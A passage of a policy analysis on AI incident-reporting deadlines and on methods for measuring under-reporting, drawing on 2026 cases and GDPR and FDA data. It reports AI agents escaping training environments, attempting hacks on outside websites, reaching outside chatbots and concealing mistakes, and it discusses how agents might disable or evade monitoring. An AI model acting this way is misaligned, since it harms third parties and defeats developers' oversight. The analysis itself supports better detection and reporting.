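| Hugging Face | Up to 5 days (11–16 July) | 4 days (16–20 July) | 1 day, to OpenAI's public announcement | 10 days |
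| Medicare portal | 44–74 days, including attribution | Included in detection | 10–40 days | 84 days |
| Outside chatbot | Minutes (alleged) | Minutes | Up to 5 days | Up to 5 days |

The Medicare portal figures are ranges because the developer learned of the event at some point in August. If it learned on 1 August, 44 days had passed and it took another 40 to tell the Australian government. If it learned on 31 August, the figures are 74 and 10. Either way, more than half the delay came before the developer knew.

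Suppose a law had made the Medicare incident reportable. With a 15-day deadline from discovery, notice on 10 September would have been on time if the developer had learned of the event on or after 26 August. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have been at least a week late whenever the developer learned of it. The shorter deadline would therefore have helped, but even a report within an hour of discovery would have reached the government at least 44 days after the event.

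For the other cases, only the total time from incident to publication can be calculated. At least 91 days passed between Anthropic's first intrusion in April and its disclosure on 30 July, and at least 96 between the German incident and the Reuters report. Google's case took at least 93 days to reach the public. These figures combine the time taken to detect an incident with the time taken to disclose it, so a company that found an April incident in June and published it in July would look as slow as one that had known since April.

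Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack itself. OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and might have taken longer without that disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping. If he is right, a well-run monitoring team could have discovered the problem before the attack reached Hugging Face, but it would then have faced an earlier reporting deadline than a slower team. A reporting window that starts at discovery therefore gives a developer no reason to look harder.

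The activity that OpenAI noticed in May came at least 41 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, so noticing it can't have counted as discovering that break-in. SB 53 doesn't cover near misses, but a rule that did might have required a report in May or June, depending on what staff saw.

Detection was much faster by September. According to Bonta, OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent in a training run had reached an outside chatbot, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. A two-hour delay hardly affects a 72-hour deadline, although it would have mattered if the agent had been doing damage. The case fits OpenAI's statement in August that it was increasing its monitoring, but it is a single case that OpenAI caught and does not show how many it missed.

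### Calls to amend SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI developer to call for changes. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

OpenAI wants California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from bypassing internal controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the main passage.

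Monitoring addresses the part of the delay that a shorter deadline does not affect. But the passage calls only for monitoring, not expressly for a duty to report the findings. If the legislature had added a monitoring requirement to SB 53 without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to watch for an attack like the one on Hugging Face but still might not have had to report it to the state.

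The proposed definition is also narrow. It would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare portal incident, and it does not require injury, which is an improvement. It might miss a malicious package that steals nothing, or an agent that contacts an outside chatbot. It would not cover agents that disable their own developer's monitoring, because no third party is involved. The second part of the request addresses preventing that behaviour, but not reporting it.

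Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, which never became law, would have covered the incident because it had several ways to trigger state involvement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, pointed instead to the bill's mandatory audits, which he said could already have been in preparation. Audits might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment even if no reporting rule applied.

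In early September, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws, in calling on AI companies to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The three said the pact would not replace legislation. It also would not change what SB 53 requires developers to report. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress and plans to introduce AI safety legislation there.

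Newsom's office at first defended the law and said it was designed to allow updates. The governor then convened a panel of four experts, and his administration published their recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting among them, along with state safety standards, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The panel also recommended cutting the reporting window for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

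Widening the definition of a reportable incident matters more for the 2026 cases than shortening the deadline. A 48-hour deadline under the existing definition would have produced no report on the Hugging Face incident. Under a wider definition, that report would have been due on 22 July, two days after OpenAI established its agents' role and a day after it told the public. The shorter deadline would have been more useful for an event like the Medicare case, which the developer did not announce straight away. Notice within 48 hours of discovery would have reached the government between 8 and 38 days sooner.

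*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment publication on putting SB 53 into practice, likewise concludes that California will need to ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents. It treats the law as a first step that should produce evidence for later policy. The 2026 incidents produced such evidence, but most of it reached the state by other routes, such as company announcements, news reports and Bonta's investigation.

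No amendment had passed by the start of December 2026. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). A week later, he said four lawmakers had drafted bills and he would issue an executive order so agencies could prepare to carry them out. According to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), a special session would let the legislation take effect immediately, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would more likely be the one to call it.

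The legislative calendar makes quick action difficult. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told KALW that all pending bills lapsed when the old session ended on 30 November (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). The new legislature meets on 7 December to organise, then adjourns until 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on "full incident reporting", but he has not said which harmless incidents this would cover.

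## How short deadlines can lead to under-reporting

If California follows its expert panel and cuts the reporting window from 15 days to 48 hours, some reports will arrive sooner, but others might never arrive. Staff who have to decide quickly may wrongly conclude that an event is not reportable. A company that misses the deadline may choose not to report at all, because a report would prove it was late. Managers can delay the finding that starts the 48 hours, and a small team may not be able to review its alerts in time.

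A short deadline can also cause over-reporting, where companies report events that fall below the threshold. The most useful data come from data protection and medical devices, where many reports are late, unnecessary or lacking in detail. These data are poor evidence of how often companies fail to report, because companies that never file don't appear in them.

### Deciding before the facts are in

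Suppose an AI agent is working on a developer's own code, and the system that monitors it records nothing for six hours. The cause could be a software fault, or the agent might have disabled the monitoring and hidden the fact, which could make this a critical safety incident. Engineers need about ten days to rebuild the missing records, and after three days a fault looks much more likely. If someone has to choose on day three between filing a report and closing the case, they will probably close it. If the agent turns out to be responsible, the result is a classification loss, even though everyone acted honestly.

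Some of the most important facts about an incident become known late. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the number of users harmed, and whether the harm can be repaired, may be hard to assess when a report is due. They suggest making such fields optional or leaving them for a follow-up. That works when the missing facts are only details of the report, but not when they determine whether the incident meets the threshold, as under a rule based on the number of deaths or affected clients.

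The Frontier Model Forum expects deadlines that require a finished analysis to lead to "premature and unreliable reports" or place unrealistic burdens on companies. The state laws do not set such deadlines. Neither outcome is a failure to report, and the Forum offers no data on how often either occurs.

### An illustrative model

A simple model helps to separate the cases in which a short deadline leads to silence from those in which it leads to over-reporting. Assume that a developer files a report when the expected penalty for silence exceeds the cost of filing:

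q × d × F > c

Here *q* is the developer's credence (subjective probability) that the event is reportable, *d* is the chance that the authority finds out about an unreported event, *F* is the penalty for not reporting, and *c* is the cost of filing, including legal review and any trouble the report brings. Suppose *F* is $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in all three states, and take invented values of 0.2 for *d* and $60,000 for *c*. The developer then files whenever *q* is above 0.3, because 0.3 × 0.2 × $1 million = $60,000.

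In the monitoring example, suppose *q* is 0.2 after 72 hours. The expected penalty is only $40,000, so the developer doesn't file. By day 15 the rebuilt records will have moved *q* either to 0.9 or to 0.05. If the early estimate was a sensible one, the probability *p* of the first outcome must satisfy:

0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.2

This gives *p* ≈ 0.176. The table applies these numbers to 1,700 similar events, a total chosen so that the results are whole numbers, and then repeats the calculation with a starting credence of 0.4.

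| Credence at 72 hours | When the developer decides | Reports filed | Reportable events caught | Unnecessary reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (340 events are reportable) | Once, at 72 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Once, on day 15 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 0.2 | At 72 hours and again on day 15 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 0.4 (680 events are reportable) | Once, at 72 hours | 1,700 | 680 | 1,020 |
| 0.4 | Once, on day 15 | 700 | 630 | 70 |

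With a starting credence of 0.2, a single decision at 72 hours misses all 340 reportable events. A decision on day 15 would catch 270 of them, or about 79%. The other 70 still look harmless on day 15, so they go unreported with either deadline.

A duty to reconsider recovers all 270 if the law accepts the second decision as timely, because the loss comes from treating the early decision as final. New York and Illinois come close to accepting it. Their 72 hours start when there are facts that support a reasonable belief. A 20% credence probably falls short of that, so the 72 hours would start only when the records pointed to the agent. But the reporting clauses do not require a developer to keep investigating. If the team closes the case on day three and nobody rebuilds the records, those facts may never be found.

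If the developer starts with a credence of 0.4 that an event is reportable, the same deadline leads to over-reporting instead. The developer reports every event at 72 hours, and 1,020 of its 1,700 reports are unnecessary. Compared with a decision on day 15, the authority receives 50 more reports of reportable events and 950 more unnecessary reports.

The size of the penalty also affects whether a developer over-reports or under-reports. For a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, the maximum penalty of $3 million lowers the filing threshold to 0.1, and the developer reports the doubtful event. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine of $300 million lowers the threshold to 0.001, so the company would report almost anything. These calculations use maximum fines, and real ones would usually be smaller. If a California court imposed a $200,000 fine, the threshold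 would be 1.5, and a developer that cared only about the fine would not report even when it was certain that it had to.

Real developers care about more than fines. Many employees will file because the law requires it, and a company that hopes to influence the next law has a reputation to protect. The chance of being found out also varies from case to case. When a victim such as Hugging Face announces a break-in, *d* is close to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.06. When an agent deceives its developer inside the company's own systems, there may be no outside witness. This model therefore gives more reason to worry about unreported deception than about unreported incidents of the other three reportable types.

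### Missing the deadline and postponing the clock

Now suppose that the law counted the 72 hours from the first alert and the developer let the deadline pass. On day 15, *q* is 0.9. Silence has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.2 × $1 million = $180,000. Filing costs $60,000 plus whatever penalty the late report attracts. If *L* is that penalty when the event proves reportable, the developer files late only if:

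$180,000 > $60,000 + 0.9L

So *L* has to be below about $133,000. If the authority punished late reports as heavily as missing ones, a developer concerned only with fines would never file late, because filing would turn a 20% risk of a penalty into a near certainty. With a shorter deadline, more companies miss it and face this choice. The state laws set no separate, lower penalty for lateness, so they leave the problem to the courts.

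Managers can avoid the problem by postponing the finding that starts the clock, as the SEC's four-day rule allows within limits. In the model, with *q* at 0.4, filing immediately costs $60,000 per event. If the developer could wait until day 15 and file only when the evidence looked bad, its average cost would be about $31,000, including the risk of a fine on unreported events. A committee that meets two weeks late therefore saves the company about $29,000 per event. A shorter window makes that delay more valuable because it leaves less time after the clock starts.

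The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that under European rules, organisations need to determine quickly whether an incident crosses a reporting threshold, because this decides whether and when the deadline starts to run. Postponing that decision usually makes the report late. It prevents the report only if the organisation never decides, for instance because the investigators are moved to the next emergency. Even when the deadline runs from the point at which the organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred, employees can avoid forming that belief by not asking questions.

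### When there are too many alerts

Automated monitors produce many alerts that people must check. Sidhu and colleagues expect it to become harder to catch incidents without overloading staff as AI systems grow. Suppose a model update triggers 120 alerts in a day and the safety team can check ten a day. If the law started a 72-hour clock at each alert, the team would have checked only 30 by the deadline, leaving 90 unexamined. A 15-day window would give it time to check them all.

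If the deadline runs from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, the 90 unread alerts don't trigger it, so the developer breaks no deadline. But the authority waits just as long to learn of anything serious among them. Extra time also helps only with a temporary surge. If 12 alerts arrive every day, the backlog grows by two a day and no reporting window is long enough. The team may respond by making the monitor less sensitive, and then incidents go undetected and the reporting rule never applies to them.

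Writing reports also takes time. If each precautionary report takes an engineer half a day, the 950 extra reports in the model use up 475 working days that the team could have spent checking alerts. A company that over-reports minor events can therefore end up under-reporting serious ones.

### What a long window can lose

Evidence may be lost during a longer reporting window. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the evidence will be better on day 15. Investigators need a record of what users asked for, what the agent did and which permissions changed. Sidhu and colleagues note that capturing all of this may require continuous monitoring, and that current AI agents' memory systems may not keep enough for an investigation. Logs of user data also raise privacy concerns, which give a company a defensible reason to delete them early.

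If the developer in the monitoring example deletes its detailed logs after seven days, a decision on day 15 is no better informed than one on day three, so *q* stays at 0.2 and the event goes unreported. An engineer who has since checked a hundred other alerts may also have forgotten why one of them looked odd. Deciding early that an event might be reportable at least gives staff a reason to save the records. It is unknown how many AI incidents go unreported for lack of evidence, so the size of this effect is as uncertain as the amount of under-reporting caused by rushed decisions.

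### Data breaches under a 72-hour rule

Since 25 May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to notify their data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has released figures on how organisations responded.

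Many organisations reported breaches that they did not have to report. In a speech, *CBI Cyber Security*, the ICO's deputy commissioner said that its breach line had received about 500 calls a week since the GDPR's breach-reporting rule began to apply (Dipple-Johnstone, 2018). In roughly a third of the calls, the caller decided after talking to an officer that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. He said that some organisations reported breaches just to be transparent, and others believed that they had to report everything. He expected some over-reporting in the early months of a new system and wanted to discourage it later.

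According to figures that the law firm Pinsent Masons obtained for the first nine months, the ICO received an average of 1,276 notifications a month and closed 7,771 matters, 66% of the incidents reported, without further action. This suggests that most reports gave the ICO little to do. Those reports may still have been necessary, since a regulator can decide that a properly reported breach needs no follow-up.

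France, Italy and Spain received monthly averages of 307, 170 and 94 breach notices. All four countries had the same 72-hour deadline, so its length can't explain why the UK received four times as many notices as France, a country of similar size, and more than thirteen times as many as Spain. Pinsent Masons blamed the British surge on a lack of detailed guidance and a fear of fines. Another possible reason for the gap is that organisations in the other three countries were failing to report breaches. Nobody knows how many reportable breaches each country had, so it is impossible to tell from the totals whether the UK was over-reporting or the others were under-reporting.

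Some reports contained very little. Dipple-Johnstone complained about callers who could say that a breach affected many customers but did not have their general counsel's permission to say more. The ICO's *Assessing and reporting breaches* tells organisations to notify within 72 hours even if some information is missing. However, a separate Pinsent Masons article describes notices that the ICO considered inappropriate because the organisations did not know whether a breach had happened. In the monitoring example, a developer on day three could not yet say whether there had been an incident, so a regulator that took the ICO's view might not want the developer's report.

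Late reports were also common. Mishcon de Reya's *One in three personal data breaches are reported “late” to ICO* (2020) cites official figures showing that 7,340 of 21,705 notifications since May 2018, or 34%, arrived after 72 hours. The firm's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported “late” to ICO* (2022) gives 37% of 32,541 notifications since 2019. The periods overlap, so the rise is weak evidence that punctuality got worse. Some of the late reports were probably lawful, because the 72-hour limit applies only where meeting it is feasible.

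These figures count against a strong version of the claim that missing a deadline stops companies from reporting, since thousands of organisations filed reports that showed they were late. But they had little reason to fear a fine. Although the maximum was £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, by December 2022 the ICO had never fined anyone for a late notification. In the model, this is a late penalty of zero, and a developer in the same position would also file late. If a regulator regularly fined late reporters, it might see fewer late reports because some companies had become punctual and others had stopped reporting.

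### Why the EU wants to allow 96 hours

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, organisations would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify authorities of a breach, and would have to notify them only of higher-risk breaches. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) states that the longer deadline was not yet law on 20 August 2026.

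The EU's data protection bodies support both changes. In their joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) expect them to reduce the administrative burden significantly without weakening protection for individuals. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* adds that the extra day would give organisations more time to gather information and determine whether they need to notify anyone. KG Legal, a Polish law firm, argues that 72 hours is too short for reliable analysis, is hard to meet over weekends and leads to incomplete or premature reports.

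A lawyer at White & Case (2026) welcomes the change but is more sceptical about its effect. He expects it to make "very little difference for most companies", because they will still need longer than 96 hours to collect detailed information and their first reports will stay general. I think he is right about complicated breaches, but the extra day could matter more than it seems for simpler ones. If staff discover a breach at six on a Friday evening, extending the window from 72 to 96 hours gives them two working days instead of one.

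These European arguments for a window longer than 72 hours concern workload and, mainly, the number of poor reports. KG Legal, for example, looks forward to fewer "precautionary" notifications. None of the arguments is that the deadline makes organisations conceal breaches, so the proposal is not evidence that short deadlines lead to under-reporting.

Even if the proposal passes, it will be hard to tell how the longer deadline affects reporting. Taylor Wessing calls the higher threshold a significant change because the current one is relatively low. The number of reports would probably fall sharply whatever happened to the deadline. A researcher could account for this by comparing only high-risk breaches before and after the change, since organisations already use the same threshold to decide when they must inform the affected people. But a new common template would still be introduced at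 the same time as the extra day.

### Late reports on medical devices

US medical device manufacturers have much longer to report. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. But RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, notes that they must report some events within five working days.

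Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4,432,548 reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA's database between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
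|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

*Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group's press release for the study, opens with a count of more than 1.2 million reports described as missing the deadline. Of these, 600,497 were demonstrably late and 685,094 had no usable date. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late.

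Two thirds of the late reports took more than 180 days, so extending the 30-day deadline to 45 or 60 days would have made few of them punctual. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, although more than 3,000 manufacturers filed under the same rule. Differences between companies evidently mattered a great deal. It is unclear from the data whether the slow companies withheld reports, had poor systems or needed time to verify what had happened. Everhart and colleagues recommend more active enforcement as a deterrent, according to MedTech Dive.

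Whether reports of more severe events are late less often depends on how one measures severity. Counting undated reports as not late, manufacturers were late with 7.4% of reports of deaths, 12.8% of reports of injuries and 14.0% of reports of malfunctions. This fits the idea that companies act faster when the harm is obvious. But among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. Higher-risk devices may be harder to investigate, or the few slow companies may make more of them. Frontier AI is arguably closer to the high-risk devices, since the developer may need weeks to work out whether its product caused the event.

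The study measures late reporting, so it cannot show how many events manufacturers never reported. Many events may never reach a manufacturer. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45% of health professionals had encountered an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable reporting rate. They still suggest that hospital staff leave many events unreported, which a manufacturer's deadline of any length does nothing to prevent.

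### No clean comparison of deadlines

About a third of UK breach reports missed a 72-hour deadline, while 16% of dated device reports to the FDA missed a 30-day one. This is consistent with short deadlines causing lateness, but deadline length may not explain the difference, because the two groups also differ in their industries, their definitions of a reportable event and how their regulators enforce the rules. Comparing the FDA's 30-day and five-day deadlines would not isolate the effect of deadline length either, because the five-day limit applies to more urgent events.

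Comparing the years before and after the GDPR doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline. The regulation also introduced a general duty to notify authorities, so any change in the number of reports reflects that duty and the fear of large fines as well as the 72-hour deadline. Companies filed too much when the SEC's rule took effect, but there was no matched group with a longer deadline to compare them with.

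No study isolates the effect of deadline length on AI incident reporting. California's reporting duty began only in January 2026 and its reports are confidential, so researchers have had little data. Evidence from other fields suggests that short deadlines could plausibly cause over-reporting and reports with little detail, but confusing thresholds and fear of fines could cause both even without a short deadline. There is also a coherent explanation for how short deadlines could cause incidents to go unreported, but no one has measured how many reports are lost this way.

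Comparing report counts across New York, Illinois and California will be a poor test of how deadlines affect reporting. The New York and Illinois deadlines, which are shorter than California's, take effect in January 2027, but developers will probably send the same report to all three states at once. New York's deadline could therefore raise or lower the number of reports California receives. If California then adopts both a 48-hour window and a wider definition, as its panel proposes, any change in its count will have at least two possible causes.

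## How under-reporting can be measured

An authority can count the reports it receives, but to calculate a reporting rate it must also know how many events developers should have reported, and nobody has a full list of those. Ecologists, drug safety researchers and engineers have methods for estimating what a list leaves out. Some of these methods would work for AI incidents, though most need records that only developers or authorities hold.

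The three shares that make up the reporting rate, for detection, classification and filing, can differ widely. Suppose a law covers 100 events at one developer in a year. Staff detect 60 of them, recognise half of those as reportable and file reports on 90% of the ones they recognise:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27

The authority receives 27 reports. These cover 90% of the events the company knew it should report, but 73 reportable events are missing. Staff never noticed 40 of them, misjudged 30 as not reportable and withheld 3. An inspector who checked only whether the company had filed what it labelled reportable would find just the 3 withheld events.

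| Method | Share it can estimate | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture (comparing two lists) | All three combined, or detection alone if one list is the developer's internal log | Two separately compiled lists, detailed enough to match events |
| Random audit of unreported alerts | Classification and filing | A complete set of alerts and their logs |
| Planted test incidents | Detection and classification | Realistic fakes, and staff who don't know about them |
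| Comparison with a closely watched sample | All three combined | The amount of use, such as agent hours, in the sample and overall |
| Bunching near a deadline or threshold | Signs of filing or classification loss, rarely a number | Hundreds of dated reports, or records of events just below the threshold |
| Correction for reports not yet received | None, but it separates late reports from missing ones | Start dates and filing dates of older reports |

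### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then take a second catch. If 40% of the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably took about 40% of all the fish.

Suppose developers report 40 events in a year and outside researchers find 30, of which 12 are also among the developers' reports. The developers therefore reported 12 of the outsiders' 30 events, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all events, the total is:

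40 × 30 / 12 = 100

This formula tends to give too high a total when the lists are short, and it fails completely when no event is on both. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

(41 × 31 / 13) − 1 ≈ 97

The two lists contain 58 different events, so about 39 are on neither. Because the lists are so short, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. The 95% range for the total is roughly 65 to 129 events, which means a reporting rate between 31% and 62%.

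The method assumes that both lists cover the same period and the same kind of event, that every entry is real, and that someone can tell when two entries describe the same event. It also assumes that events on one list are no more likely than other events to appear on the second. Publicity breaks this assumption, because a case in the news is easy for outsiders to find and hard for a developer to leave out.

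Suppose there are 100 events, and 20 of them make the news. Developers report 16 of those 20, and outsiders also find 16. Of the 80 quiet events, developers report 24 and outsiders find 14. If the lists are otherwise independent, about 13 publicised events and 4 quiet ones will be on both. The lists then have 40 and 30 entries with an overlap of 17, which gives an estimate of about 71 events (40 × 30 / 17). Of the 47 events on neither list, the estimate accounts for only 18. Estimating publicised and quiet events separately would give a total close to 100.

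Outsiders can also cause the opposite error. If they look only for events that developers have not disclosed, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

Some events cannot appear on an outsider's list. For example, if an agent deceives its developer inside the company's own network, the deception leaves no trace on any outside website. Capture-recapture leaves such events out of the estimated total. They are also the only type of event that California requires developers to report before any harm occurs.

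Because developers' reports are confidential, the authority would have to do the matching. It would also have to keep duplicate reports, or record them before merging, because it needs the overlap between sources to estimate under-reporting. Wei and Heim describe such overlap in the US database of wildlife collisions, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

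### Outside lists of agent activity

The research organisation Transluce has published a dataset that could serve as an outside list. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that opens web addresses to check them for threats. Agents had used the service to reach pages they could not open directly. The dataset holds about 30,000 scans from between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents.

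The scans include attempts to hack three public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. All three attempts apparently failed, and the agents seem to have been doing ordinary data retrieval. The records also show agent activity on 6 March, at least two months before any publicly known case, and contain weaker evidence of it from November 2025. Cable and colleagues warn that the public records are incomplete because the service also allows private scans.

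The dataset shows large gaps in the public record, but the developer may have known about the activity without publishing it. Estimating how much of the activity the developer detected would require comparing the dataset with its own internal log.

A week later the team searched a second source, the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) reports two more cases from that search, failed attempts to hack the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. These suggest that the first search was far from complete. But nobody can estimate a total from the overlap between the two reports, because the second was meant to cover only additional cases.

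A comparison with OpenAI's own disclosures is more promising, but the result depends heavily on how the two lists are matched. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that OpenAI disclosed cases involving two federal bodies, the SEC and the Census Bureau. The Transluce team named seven: the White House, the Departments of War, Justice, Commerce and Education, the CDC and the SEC. The SEC is on both lists. The Census Bureau is part of the Commerce Department, so the lists share two bodies if the analyst counts that as a match and one if not. Chapman's formula gives a total of 7 with two matches and 11 with one. Neither total is very reliable, because they count government bodies rather than incidents and the team could not attribute all of the activity to OpenAI.

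Matching individual incidents is even harder, because compilers count them differently. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the Department of Education's website, apparently to answer a single question about school counsellors. One series of these requests included a hacking attempt. A compiler could count all this as one incident or as more than 200,000. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted the 19 unsanctioned actions in its July test separately, while the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page counts them as one incident.

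Public incident databases are poor candidates for capture-recapture because they rely on the same publicity. The AI Incident Database's entry on the British test is based on AISI's own account and press stories. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's incident monitor also searches reputable media for cases. Two databases that follow the same newspapers will overlap heavily, which makes the record look more complete than it is.

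Different definitions have the reverse effect. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, whether or not anyone was at risk. The AI Incident Database requires alleged harm or near harm. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searches public sources for a narrower class, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. An analyst comparing any two of these lists would first have to remove the events that meet only one list's definition.

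Volunteers have added more cases, but not through the unconnected searches that the method assumes. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports six independent investigations that found more than ten previously undisclosed websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding sites after an earlier Reuters story about a German wiki. People who start from the same story may follow the same leads, so six investigations provide less information than six unconnected lists would. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report, so the first investigators could not have counted it.

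Some cases have no known developer. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page includes a series of searches for historical newspapers by an unknown model with an unknown operator. Such cases affect the estimate of under-reporting whether they are kept or dropped, because an analyst who keeps one will probably treat it as unreported, and one who drops it may leave out a real event.

### What monitors miss

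As noted earlier, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Both figures come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. The AI services' monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% against 3.8%.

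The team offers two reasons for the gap: 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. A model's faulty answers, for instance, were often discovered only when users complained.

Although these were service faults, the figures set an upper limit on automated detection at Microsoft. Monitors reported 61.7% of the incidents the company knew about, and their share of all incidents must be lower if some went unnoticed. Capture-recapture could estimate how many went unnoticed, but only if staff recorded which incidents monitors and people each found independently, not just who raised the alarm first.

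A second search of the same logs also sets an upper limit on the share of incidents or other items that the first search found. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic's first scan of its test transcripts missed one of four incidents, so it found at most 75% of them. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the passwords and other secrets that the company later recovered by reproducing the attacker's decoding method.

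In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's reported cases, monitors covered only 20% of samples. If a company picks its samples at random, a one-off event has a 20% chance of falling in them. A behaviour that occurs in ten samples has a much better chance of showing up at least once:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Partial monitoring is better at catching repeated behavior than single escapes. One such behavior, in which models wrote themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, took six weeks to catch. If monitoring covers a random one-fifth of activity, an analyst can estimate the total number of events by multiplying the number found by five.

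Planted test incidents measure detection more directly. Someone outside the monitoring team inserts realistic fake incidents into the logs without warning the staff. If staff notice 30 of 50 fakes and correctly classify 15 of those 30 as reportable, the estimated rates are 60% for detection and 50% for classification. Filing is harder to test because nobody should send a state office a false report, but the exercise could stop at a finished draft.

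With 50 fake incidents, the 95% range for detection is still wide, at about 46% to 72%. The bigger weakness is that designers can plant only the kinds of incident they have thought of, which makes the results look too good. If nobody imagined that agents would turn a software repository into a message board, no fake would have tested for it. Staff may also recognise the fakes and handle them with unusual care, which would inflate the results further.

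The test should follow each fake incident past the first alert, because a test that only counted alerts would record a success even if the alert didn't bring in any staff. During the attack on Hugging Face, the company's security software combined the early signals into a clear sign of an attack but rated the alert's severity too low to summon the staff on call.

Developers can also test their monitors by replaying real incidents. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it assessed the monitor. A better test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen.

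### Auditing the alerts that staff closed

An auditor can look for missing reports among the alerts that a developer closed without filing. Suppose there are 10,000 of these in a year. The auditor picks 300 at random, reads the underlying logs and finds no reportable event. If a share *p* of all the alerts were reportable, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be:

(1 − p)^300

The probability of finding no missed events in the sample falls to 5% when *p*, the share of alerts that are missed events, is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer. One per cent of 10,000 alerts is about 100 missed events. If the developer filed 40 reports that year, an audit that found no missed events would still be consistent with the developer having reported only 40 of 140 events, or 29%.

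To show with the same confidence that no more than ten reportable events remain, the auditor would have to read about 2,600 alerts and find none that were reportable. If the original 300 alerts had instead included 3 reportable events, the best estimate would be 100 missed events, with a 95% range of about 20 to 290.

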